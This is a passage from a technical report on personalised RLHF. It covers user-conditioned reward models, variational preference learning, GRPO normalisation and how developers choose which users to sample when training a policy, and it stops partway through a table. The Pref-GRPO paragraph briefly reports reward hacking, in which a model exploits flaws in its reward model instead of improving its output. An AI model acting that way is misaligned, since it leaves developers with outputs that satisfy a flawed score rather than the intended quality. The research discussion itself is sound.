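# Choosing which users to sample when training a policy against a user-conditioned reward model

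## Reward models and policies that take the user as an input

A user-conditioned reward model is a neural network that scores an answer to a prompt for a particular user, so the same terse reply can score high for one person and low for another. Developers build these models to adapt language models to people who want different things. When they train a language model against one, they must choose which user to score each answer for. Ordinary training doesn't require this choice because it doesn't involve individual users.

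### Learning a reward from choices

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which a person picks one of two answers to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to the picks. Finally, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In this step the language model is called the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that selects actions.

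Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to build InstructGPT. Human evaluators preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a leading model, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and is used mainly where quality is a matter of preference.

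A pick is not a score, so the second step needs a model that links the two. Almost everybody uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a person chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If the gap between two answers' scores is 0, each is equally likely to be picked. If the gap is 1, the higher-scoring answer is picked about 73% of the time, and if it is 3, about 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. The formula uses only the gap between scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores changes neither the predicted choices nor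 the best policy.

### One reward for people who disagree

That formula has no term for the person who chose. When two annotators pick different answers, the fitted model has to treat the difference as noise around a shared ranking, a limitation of the standard procedure that *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out. Some disagreement is noise, but much of it is not. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. The clearest example is the annotator's identity.

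Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Its developers ask customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather see something else. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly better for most customers but much worse for the students who need the money.

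Suppose 80% of the customers are well off and everyone chooses consistently. Then 80% of the comparisons go against the grant, and the Bradley–Terry fit puts the reward gap between the two answers at $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. That gap describes a person who turns the grant down four times in five, but every actual customer either always or never turns it down. The gap also doesn't reflect how much the grant matters to anyone, since every comparison counts equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly paired alternatives, the pooled reward ranks the alternatives by their Borda count, the average probability that an alternative beats the others.

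How a policy trained on a pooled reward fails depends on how users disagree. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, found two kinds of failure in simulated robot tasks. In a maze where users wanted the agent to reach different goals, the pooled reward averaged over the goals, and the policy ended up somewhere no user wanted. In a household task where most of the simulated users wanted a bowl on the desk, the pooled reward favored the desk and ignored the other users' preferences. Pooling can fail even when users don't have opposed preferences. *PEBS* (2026) finds that when annotators merely use a 0–100 rating scale differently, the pooled model fits an average that matches no actual annotator.

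### Giving the reward model a user

One repair is to fit several Bradley–Terry models, one for each subpopulation, and treat the data as a mixture of them, as *MiCRo* (2025) does. A more flexible one is to keep a single network and give it another input:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,u) - r(x,y_2,u)\big).$$

Here $u$ is the user context, the input that represents the user. It can be a written profile. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test set for personalized reward models, pairs each query with a user profile, an answer that fits what the user wants and an answer that violates it. The context can also be a set of preference weights for named objectives such as helpfulness or brevity, a record of the user's past choices, or a list of numbers that a network has learned to compute from those choices.

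Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning uses the last approach. It needs only several comparisons labelled by the same person, without a profile or demographic data. The design comes from the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each data point into a short random code and reconstructs the data from it. Here the data are one user's choices, and the code is a latent vector $z$, a list of numbers that summarises the user's preferences. A training step for a language reward model runs as follows.

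1. Pick an annotator $h$ and a handful of pairs that $h$ has labelled, at most eight in the language experiments.
2. Run each prompt and answer through a frozen language model to get an embedding, a numerical summary of the text. A small network merges the two embeddings of each pair, and an attention layer combines the pairs into a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every dimension of $z$. This part is the encoder. Its output is a Gaussian distribution $q_\psi(z \mid D_h)$, the posterior, which covers the values of $z$ that remain plausible after the choices $D_h$.
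3. Draw one $z$ from the posterior.
4. Take a further pair from the same annotator, append $z$ to the embedding of each answer, and compute the two rewards $r_\phi(x,y,z)$ with a second network, the decoder.
5. Compare the rewards with the choice that $h$ actually made, and update both networks.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the objective that these steps maximise in the notation of prompts and answers:

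$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\psi(z\mid D_h),\;(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_h}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w,z) - r_\phi(x,y_l,z)\big)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\psi(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big].$$

The outer average runs over annotators. Inside it, the first term is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood of the chosen answer $y_w$ over the rejected answer $y_l$, with $z$ as an extra input, and it is high when the latent vector computed from a person's choices predicts that person's choices well. The second term is a penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another and equals zero when they coincide. $p(z)$ is the prior, the distribution over $z$ that the method assumes before it has any choice from the user, normally a standard Gaussian. For that prior the penalty works out to

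$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\big),$$

so it grows whenever the encoder moves a mean away from 0 or a variance away from 1.

Both terms come from a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the choices, which the objective equals when $\beta = 1$. The exact likelihood is impractical to compute because it requires averaging over every possible $z$. Changing $\beta$ changes the balance between the two terms. A heavy penalty pulls all users towards the same distribution, and if they all reach it, $z$ carries no information about the user, a failure known as posterior collapse. With a light penalty, the encoder can put users wherever prediction is best, but nothing makes the overall distribution of their latent vectors match the prior. Poddar and colleagues cycled $\beta$ between 0 and 1 in the control tasks and set it to 0.0001 on a toy dataset about pets. On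 their main language dataset they set it to 0, which removed the second term.

To score answers for a new user, the system collects a few comparisons from that user, runs the encoder on them, and uses the resulting $z$. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a version of the method that sets the variance to zero during evaluation, so the same choices always give the same vector.

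In its first tests, variational preference learning outperformed a pooled reward model. The main language dataset, UltraFeedback-P, has simulated users who each judge answers by one attribute. With two kinds of user, one judging by helpfulness and the other by honesty, a pooled reward model built on GPT-2 predicted 49.8% of choices and variational preference learning predicted 74.8%. With four kinds, the figures were 53.5% and 61.5%. The pooled model scored near chance in the two-user case partly because Poddar and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the two users disagreed. Variational preference learning does use the user's labels, since it did no better than the pooled model when half of them were wrong, which leaves no information in them. It still did better when a quarter were wrong.

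Later evidence is less favourable. Kim and Kim retrained the method on Llama 3 models and found almost no gain over a pooled reward on either version of UltraFeedback-P. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, describes the wider record as mixed, with ordinary reward models matching or beating personalised ones in some studies. In their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues trained reward models but no policies; they trained policies only in the simulated control tasks.

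### The policy and its users

A user-conditioned reward model does nothing for anybody until a policy learns from it. The objective for that step is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; u \sim \rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x,u)}\big[r(x,y,u)\big] \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,u)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The policy $\pi$ answers a prompt drawn from the dataset $D$ for a user drawn from $\rho$, and the reward model scores the answer for that user. The training objective is this score minus $\tau$ times the policy's divergence from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is the language model before reinforcement learning. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this penalty keeps the policy close to the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. Most papers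 also write $\beta$ for the penalty's weight, although it is unrelated to the $\beta$ that ties the encoder to the prior.

The policy in the formula receives $u$ itself. A policy may instead receive only evidence about the user, such as earlier messages, or no information about the user at all. With no information, $\pi(\cdot\mid x,u)$ becomes $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$, so the policy has the same distribution of responses to a given prompt for every user in $\rho$.

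Rewards for different users also have to be comparable. A constant that depends on the prompt and the user drops out, for the same reason as before, but a difference in scale does not. Poddar and colleagues found that their learned rewards had vastly different scales for different values of $z$, which makes it harder to train one policy for all of them. They therefore replace a state's raw reward with the average probability, for that $z$, that the user would prefer it to other states in the data. This average always lies between 0 and 1.

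Most of the objective is settled before this step begins. The prompts come from a dataset, the reward model comes from the previous step, the reference policy is the starting point, and developers tune $\tau$ by trial. No earlier step fixes $\rho$, the training user distribution. The reward model will return a score for a latent vector drawn from the prior (as Poddar and colleagues did in the control tasks), the history of a real annotator, or an invented persona. Developers are therefore free to choose $\rho$, and the rest of this report is about that choice.

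The users sampled from $\rho$ in training need not match either the annotator population or the deployment population. The annotators are the people, real or simulated, whose choices trained the reward model, and they limit which users the scores can be trusted for. The deployment population is everyone the finished policy serves. Lambert notes that professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular language models, and considers it an open question how well their preferences carry over to downstream users. In the admissions example, the developers could draw low-income students half the time, even if such students made up a fifth of the annotators and an unknown share of the eventual users.

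A pooled reward would not allow this, because it already reflects the proportions of each kind of user among the annotators, as the figure of 1.39 showed. A user-conditioned reward, if it works, represents each kind of user's preferences separately, so the proportions can be chosen when training the policy.

Even someone who wants to copy those proportions may find them hard to recover. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that finite data on choices between two answers cannot identify the distribution of preferences among differing annotators, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Theoretical work often avoids this problem by assuming a single population. Kang also uses $\rho$, but for one distribution that determines both who gives feedback and over whom the policy's performance is averaged. Here, $\rho$ refers only to the distribution from which users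 are drawn in training.

### A running example

We can compare choices of $\rho$ in a very small example with one prompt and two possible answers, one short and one long. For the 75% of annotators who are type A, the short answer has reward 1 and the long answer has reward 0. For the other 25%, who are type B, the rewards are reversed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a type A annotator picks the short answer about 73% of the time, and a type B annotator picks it about 27% of the time.

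The reference policy gives each answer half the time, and $\tau = 0.5$. A policy that always gave the same answer would have a divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ from the reference, and so a penalty of about 0.35, while the right answer earns 1 more in reward than the wrong one. The 75 to 25 split describes only the annotators. We have not yet specified how often each type appears in $\rho$ or among the people served, or whether the policy can tell the types apart.

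## What the choice of user distribution changes

Whether $\rho$ matters depends mostly on what the policy knows about its user. In one idealised case $\rho$ makes no difference, and the ways real training departs from that case show where $\rho$ matters.

### When the distribution makes no difference

Suppose the policy receives the true user context, has unlimited capacity and trains until nothing improves. Its answers for one user then put no constraint on its answers for another, so the objective splits into a separate problem for each prompt and user. For one such pair, define

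$$\pi^*(y\mid x,u) = \frac{1}{Z(x,u)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y,u)}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $Z(x,u)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $r = \tau \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau \ln Z$. Putting that into the objective for the pair turns reward minus penalty into

$$\tau \ln Z(x,u) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,u)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x,u)\big).$$

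The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is a divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. This optimum is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\tau)$ and then rescaled. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe this form as logarithmic pooling, which combines the reference policy's probabilities and the reward in a weighted geometric average.

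Averaging over prompts and users gives the whole objective:

$$J(\pi) = C - \tau\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;u\sim\rho}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,u)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x,u)\big)\Big],$$

where $C$ does not depend on the policy. The distribution $\rho$ only sets the weights on the divergences. A policy that can bring all of them to zero will do so whatever the weights are, as long as they are positive. If the college-admissions chatbot knew each student's circumstances, sampling low-income students five times as often would not change its ideal answer to anyone.

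### Where the result breaks down

The formula covers only users in the support of $\rho$, meaning those it can draw. If the developers in the running example sampled only type A, the objective would have no term for type B, so a policy with a separate setting for each type would leave type B at the reference policy's 50–50. A neural network would more likely carry over what it learned from type A and give type B the short answer too.

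Training also stops before it reaches the optimum. In plain gradient ascent, $\rho(u)$ multiplies the gradient for user $u$, so the policy learns rare users' preferences more slowly. In the running example, with 75/25 sampling and one parameter per type, type B's chance of getting the long answer is still about 0.68 when type A's chance of getting the short one reaches 0.80. Both would eventually reach the same value, but if training stops at that point, the policy serves type B worse.

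In a real network all users share the same parameters, so an update for one user can help or harm another. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) measured a case of this. They wrote a user's preference weights into the prompt, trained one model for all weights, and varied only how they sampled the weights. Sampling mostly near equal weights was enough when the two objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness. When the objectives were humour and helpfulness, the same sampling collapsed the range of trade-offs the model could offer, and sampling near the extremes restored it. Changing only the distribution fixed the problem, so limited model capacity alone can't have caused it. They then adapted the distribution during training, because they found no fixed choice that suits every pair of objectives.

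The largest departure comes when the policy doesn't see the user. It must then give everybody the same distribution of answers, and it cannot bring the divergences to zero unless all users want the same thing. Because $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ is the same for every $u$, the reward can be averaged first, and the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\rho}\big[r(x,y,u)\big]\Big).$$

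The solution now depends on $\rho$. A policy that receives some evidence about its user falls between the two cases, and $\rho$ acts as its prior over users.

### The running example, solved

When the policy can see the user, the right answer earns 1 more reward than the wrong one. With $\tau = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of the right answer by $e^{1/0.5} \approx 7.39$, which raises its probability from 0.5 to $7.39/8.39 \approx 0.88$. Type A users then get the short answer and type B users the long one, each 88% of the time, under any $\rho$ that includes both types.

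When the policy cannot see the user and sampling is 75/25, the short answer has an average reward of 0.75 and the long one 0.25. The odds of the short answer are $e^{0.5/0.5} \approx 2.72$, so its probability is 0.73. Under equal sampling, the average rewards are equal and the probability stays at 0.50. The discussion of reward scale below covers the last row of the table.

| Training set-up | User visible: type A gets short | User visible: type B gets long | User hidden: anyone gets short |
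|---|---|---|---|
| 75% A, 25% B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 75% A, 25% B, type B's rewards tripled | 0.88 | 0.998 | 0.50 |

The hidden-user policy gives the short answer 73% of the time, whereas mixing the two personalised policies in proportions 75 to 25 would give it 69% of the time. The results differ because training averages the rewards rather than the finished policies.

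Suppose the deployment population is also 75% type A. Sampling in those proportions gives type A an average reward of 0.73 and type B 0.27, for an overall average of 0.62. Equal sampling gives both types 0.50, which lowers the overall average by 0.12 but nearly doubles type B's reward. Whether that is a good trade is a value judgment. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) takes a utilitarian approach, defining the target as the sum of users' utilities, which corresponds to setting $\rho$ to the population distribution.

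The value of showing the policy its user depends on $\rho$ too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, consider two candidate answers, let $z_u$ be the probability that user $u$ prefers the first, and ask how often the user prefers the answer that the policy picks. They prove that a policy that sees the user never does worse than one that doesn't, and that the gain is

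$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\,|z_u - \tfrac12|\,\big] - \big|\,\mathbb{E}_u[z_u] - \tfrac12\,\big|.$$

In the running example, $z_u$ is 0.73 for type A and 0.27 for type B. Personalising gains about 0.12 when users are split 75/25 between the two types, and about 0.23 when they are split 50/50. In a choice between two answers, the gain is zero if all users prefer the same one, even if some prefer it much more strongly than others.

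### Reward scale as a hidden weight

These results take the rewards at face value. Suppose instead that the reward model multiplies everything it returns for user $u$ by a factor $c_u$. The hidden-user optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_u \rho(u)\,c_u\,r(x,y,u)\Big),$$

where $\rho(u)$ and $c_u$ appear only as a product. Doubling a user's rewards therefore has the same effect as doubling that user's sampling weight. More exactly, with $S = \sum_u \rho(u)c_u$, the policy is the one that sampling with probabilities $\rho(u)c_u/S$ and a penalty weight of $\tau/S$ would produce. If type B's rewards triple, the products are 0.75 and 0.75. The hidden-user policy moves from 0.73 to 0.50, as if the developers had sampled the types equally, though they never touched $\rho$.

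When the policy is conditioned on the user, reward scale can't shift weight between users in the ideal case, but a larger scale weakens the effect of the penalty. Type B's reward gap is now 3, so the odds are $e^{3/0.5} \approx 403$, and type B gets the long answer 99.8% of the time. Cutting the penalty to a third for type B alone would have produced the same policy. With shared parameters, the larger gradients from type B also compete with type A's.

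The comparisons don't guarantee that rewards for different users share a scale. Poddar and colleagues illustrate this with two reward functions that fit a user's choice equally well, one giving the two states 100 and 50 and the other giving them 50 and 0, but these differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect the policy. Scale is a problem because a Bradley–Terry reward gap measures how consistently a user chooses, so a user whose rewards are three times as large may just be very sure about something trivial. If a user always makes the same choice between two options, as many simulated users do, a larger gap always fits slightly better, so the learned gap depends on when training stopped and how much regularisation it used.

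Economists call this the problem of comparing utilities between people. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) cites a 1977 result by d'Aspremont and Gevers, which traces Arrow's impossibility theorem on voting to the assumption that utilities are purely ordinal and so not comparable across people. Extra data can help, and the paper adds the time a labeller takes to choose. Its model assumes that the difference in utility sets how fast a person moves towards a decision, and that everyone shares the same decision threshold. The shared threshold makes utilities comparable across people, but the choices themselves can't confirm that people share one. Asking for scores from 0 to 100 doesn't remove the problem either, because people use the scale differently, as *PEBS* describes.

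### Replacing rewards with preference probabilities

The preference probability that Poddar's team uses in place of the raw reward of a state $s$ is an average over a comparison set $C$ of states:

$$\tilde r(s,z) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{s'\in C} \sigma\big(r(s,z) - r(s',z)\big).$$

In the control tasks, the comparison set $C$ holds 1,000 states picked at random from a dataset of recorded behaviour. For each recorded trajectory, the algorithm draws one latent vector $z$ from the prior, scores every state in the trajectory against $C$ for that $z$, and stores the scores with $z$. It then trains the policy on the relabelled data with Implicit Q-Learning, a reinforcement-learning method that learns only from recorded behaviour. Poddar and colleagues call the combination VPL + SPO because the reward resembles the one in Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), although SPO compares a policy's outputs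 with one another rather than with a fixed set.

They compared four versions on the maze task:

- No scaling left the learned rewards as they were.
- Batch scaling divided each reward by the average reward over a sample of states for the same $z$. The results were "catastrophic", which is unsurprising. A Bradley–Terry reward has an arbitrary zero point, so the average can land near zero, where the division explodes, or below zero, where it reverses the user's preferences.
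- Maximum scaling divided the rewards in the dataset by the largest reward for any latent vector. It worked reasonably well, though the team considers it unprincipled.
- VPL + SPO had the highest success rate.

The advantage didn't appear in every task. When a robot arm had to place a box, maximum scaling did about as well, which the team attributes to a dataset without poor trajectories. The household tasks didn't need scaling, because the robot makes a single decision and takes the option with the highest reward for the inferred user. Multiplying every option's reward by the same positive number doesn't change which option is highest.

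Preference probabilities limit differences in scale but don't remove them. Suppose the comparison set in the running example contains the two answers. Type A's gap of 1 becomes $\sigma(1) - 0.5 \approx 0.23$, and type B's tripled gap of 3 becomes $\sigma(3) - 0.5 \approx 0.45$. Type B now counts about twice as much as type A instead of three times, and it could never count more than 2.2 times as much, however large its raw rewards grew. Both gaps are smaller, so $\tau$ has to be smaller too. If it falls far enough to put type A back at 0.88 in the visible case, the hidden-user policy gives the short answer with probability 0.63, which undoes a little over half of the shift that tripling caused.

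The new reward is also a different quantity, each user's own Borda count, so it depends on which alternatives are in the comparison set. If the set were filled with terrible answers, all decent answers would score close to 1 and their rewards would barely differ.

### Normalisation when a group shares one user

Many developers now train language models with an algorithm that does its own rescaling. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, came out of DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning and also trained its R1 model. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ answers, scores them, and gives answer $i$ the advantage

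$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Adding a constant to all the rewards in the group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change any advantage.

If the reward model scores the whole group for the same user, the scale of that user's rewards therefore cancels out. Vojnovic and Yun derive closed formulas for where GRPO settles on a prompt with two possible answers. In the running example with the user visible, these formulas give each type's preferred answer a probability of 0.81 for groups of two and 0.95 as groups become very large, compared with 0.88 at the exact optimum. The numbers differ partly because GRPO's penalty, as usually implemented, behaves like the divergence with its two arguments swapped. Tripling type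 B's rewards changes neither GRPO probability.

When the policy can't see the user, the result depends on whether the trainer averages rewards over users before normalising them. If the trainer instead draws one user for each pair of answers, three pairs in four favour the short answer, and the formula gives it a probability of 0.71. If the trainer averages first, the short answer wins every comparison. GRPO discards the margin, so the probability is 0.81, as if all users had agreed. With a 51/49 split, drawing one user per pair gives the short answer a probability of 0.51, while averaging first still gives it 0.81.

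Drawing a single user per group can also make the training signal noisy or remove it entirely, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found for film recommendations in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. In their Reddit data, an average of 5.3 people answer each request, and they mostly name different films. The standard recipe scores a group of eight recommended lists against one of those people, without telling the model which one. The choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. In 55% of comparisons, all eight lists got the same score, so the model learned nothing from them. Scoring against everyone who replied cut that share to 12%.

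For a fixed advantage scale, averaging the reward over the people who replied provably leaves the expected update unchanged and can only lower its variance. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so its scale isn't fixed. If 40 people replied and only one list contains a film that anyone named, and only one person named it, the standard deviation is tiny. Dividing by it can make that film's training signal as strong as if all 40 had named it. Li's group therefore counts a film as correct if anybody named it. This keeps rewards at 0 or 1 but changes the training objective, because a film named by one person now scores the same as a film named by all 40.

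Across ten combinations of model and dataset, their method reached the standard recipe's 2,000-step validation score in 25% to 53% as many steps. When training continued until neither method improved, the final scores were much closer. This pattern fits a noisy estimate of roughly the same goal better than two different goals, but because the method changes the target, the experiment can't cleanly separate the two explanations.

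Sampling from the same data also sets how much weight each request gets. If every reply becomes a training example, a request with 40 replies comes up 40 times as often as a request with one. Li and colleagues sample each request equally instead. A developer who draws from a table of annotator–prompt pairs is choosing a distribution over prompts as well as users, without noticing.

### Normalisation when a group mixes users

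Training goes wrong faster when one group contains answers scored for different users. For example, a group might contain two answers for type A, with rewards of 1 for short and 0 for long, and two for type B, with rewards of 10 for short and 11 for long. The extra 10 is the same for both of type B's answers, so it should be harmless. But the group mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is about 5.0, so type A's short answer, which is right, gets an advantage of −0.90, while type B's short answer, which is wrong, gets +0.90. With a separate group for each type, the right answers would get +1 and the wrong ones −1.

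Zhang and colleagues bound the error in such an advantage by two terms. One grows with the distance between the user's average reward and the pooled average, and the other with the difference between the user's standard deviation and the pooled one. They call the result a structural bias of GRPO, but the two terms have different effects when the policy is conditioned on the user. An error in the baseline that is the same for all of a user's answers cancels out over many samples, so it mainly adds noise. An error in the scale does not cancel out, because all users in the group share one divisor, which leaves the differences between their reward scales in the policy's updates.

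Their remedy keeps a running mean and variance of the personalised reward for each user. The algorithm divides by that user's standard deviation and uses the running mean to set a lower bound on the baseline. A separate term with ordinary group normalisation covers general answer quality. The running estimates need enough history to be reliable, which is hardest to get for users whom $\rho$ seldom draws.

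Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, use a similar idea, P-GRPO, which keeps a running mean and standard deviation of rewards for each cluster of similar users. They motivate it by the harm of treating different users' rewards as exchangeable, yet in their algorithm every group already belongs to one prompt and one preference cluster. P-GRPO differs from standard GRPO in comparing each answer's reward with all of the cluster's rewards so far, rather than with the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt.

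The numerical argument for P-GRPO is weak. It rests on pass/fail rewards, where the average size of a GRPO advantage is 0.60 for clusters whose answers pass 90% or 10% of the time and 1.00 for a cluster at 50%, so that the 50% cluster dominates. But if GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, the averages would be 0.18 and 0.50, which is a wider imbalance. And if a cluster's pass rate is the same on every prompt, its running mean and standard deviation equal those of a large group, so P-GRPO also produces 0.60 and 1.00.

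The experiments are more persuasive. On MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, a Qwen3-8B model had to pick the film a user watched next.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO normalised by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

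Only P-GRPO's gain over GRPO was statistically significant, and assigning users to clusters at random removed it. Variational preference learning came within half a point of P-GRPO on average, but its performance varied far more between clusters, which an average over $\rho$ would hide. The test provides little evidence about learned reward scales, because the reward depended mainly on whether the model named the right film and so had the same range for every user.

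### When the reward barely separates the answers

Group normalisation handles users who barely care which answer they get badly. Suppose the running example also has a type C, with a reward of 0.01 for the short answer and 0 for the long one. The exact optimum gives type C the short answer 50.5% of the time. GRPO gives it 81% of the time with groups of two and 95% with very large groups, the same as for type A, because dividing by the standard deviation makes the 0.01 difference count as much as a large one. Vojnovic and Yun point out that this division is equivalent to multiplying the penalty weight by the standard deviation, so the penalty almost vanishes when the rewards differ very little.

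A gap that small may just be error in the reward model. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports this problem in image generation, where reward models often give nearly equal scores to similar images generated from the same prompt. It calls the inflated signal an "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking to it, meaning that the model exploits flaws in the reward instead of making better images. It instead bases the reward on pairwise preferences between the images, much as VPL + SPO does with states.

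Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would also solve type C's problem. Combined with a correctly computed penalty, it restores the exact optimum from the start of this section, but also the arbitrary differences in scale between users. Dividing by a user's long-run standard deviation is a compromise. It puts users on a roughly common scale and still lets a prompt count for little when the user is nearly indifferent to it, provided the user has strong preferences on other prompts.

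## Sampling latent users from a prior or from inferred users

When the user context is a latent vector, developers can draw users for policy training in two ways. Poddar and colleagues draw a vector from the prior, in effect inventing a user. Kim and Kim propose picking an annotator, running the encoder on that person's choices and drawing a vector from the posterior. The two methods give the policy the same mix of users only if the annotators' posteriors average to the prior, which training the reward model doesn't guarantee.

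### The two procedures

| Step | Poddar and colleagues: draw from the prior | Kim and Kim: draw from a posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take a recorded trajectory. | Draw an annotator $h$ from the data. |
| 2 | Draw one $z$ from the prior $p(z)$. | Run the encoder on $h$'s choices and draw $z$ from $q_\psi(z\mid D_h)$. |
| 3 | Compute the reward $r(s,z)$ of every state $s$ in the trajectory. | Let the policy answer a prompt, $y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x,z)$. |
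| 4 | Store the rewards and $z$ with the trajectory. | Compute $r(x,y,z)$ and subtract $\tau$ times the divergence from the reference policy. |
| 5 | After relabelling every trajectory, train $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ on the stored data with Implicit Q-Learning. | Update the policy and return to step 1. |

In the left-hand procedure, $z$ stays fixed for a whole trajectory because a user doesn't change halfway through a task. Trajectories are paired with users at random, so the recordings don't need user labels. A recorded trip to the red corner of a maze may get the latent vector of a user who wants the blue corner, and the policy then learns from the low rewards what to avoid for that user. But each trajectory gets only one latent vector, so with the 5,000 trajectories of the robot-arm task, the policy trains on at most 5,000 invented users.

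Kim and Kim state the objective in an appendix on the method's potential but give no algorithm, so the right-hand column shows the training loop that the objective implies. They never ran this loop, and their experiments measure only how well the reward model predicts choices and how much of the latent vector it uses.

After training, both procedures infer $z$ from a new user's choices. Kim and Kim's policy would therefore train on the kind of vector it later receives, while Poddar's trains on draws from the prior but later receives draws from posteriors.

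### When the two agree

If a developer draws each of $N$ annotators equally often, the latent vectors in the right-hand column follow the pooled posterior,

$$\bar q(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{N} q_\psi(z\mid D_h).$$

So $\rho$ is $\bar q(z)$ in one procedure and $p(z)$ in the other. The encoder penalty pushes these two distributions together, but only as part of a larger quantity. Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, split the penalty into two terms. For a single user, add and subtract $\ln \bar q(z)$ inside the divergence:

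$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\psi(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\psi(z\mid D_h)}\Big[\ln\frac{q_\psi(z\mid D_h)}{\bar q(z)}\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{q_\psi(z\mid D_h)}\Big[\ln\frac{\bar q(z)}{p(z)}\Big].$$

Averaging over users gives

$$\frac1N\sum_h D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\psi(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = \underbrace{I(h;z)}_{\text{information about the user}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)}_{\text{mismatch with the prior}}.$$

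The first term, the mutual information, measures how much $z$ reveals about whose choices produced it. It is zero if every user has the same posterior and reaches its maximum, $\ln N$, when no two posteriors overlap. The second term is zero exactly when the two sampling procedures draw $z$ from the same distribution.

Hoffman and Johnson measured both terms for autoencoders trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The figures are in nats, units of information based on the natural logarithm.

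| Latent dimensions | Average penalty | Information about the image | Mismatch with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

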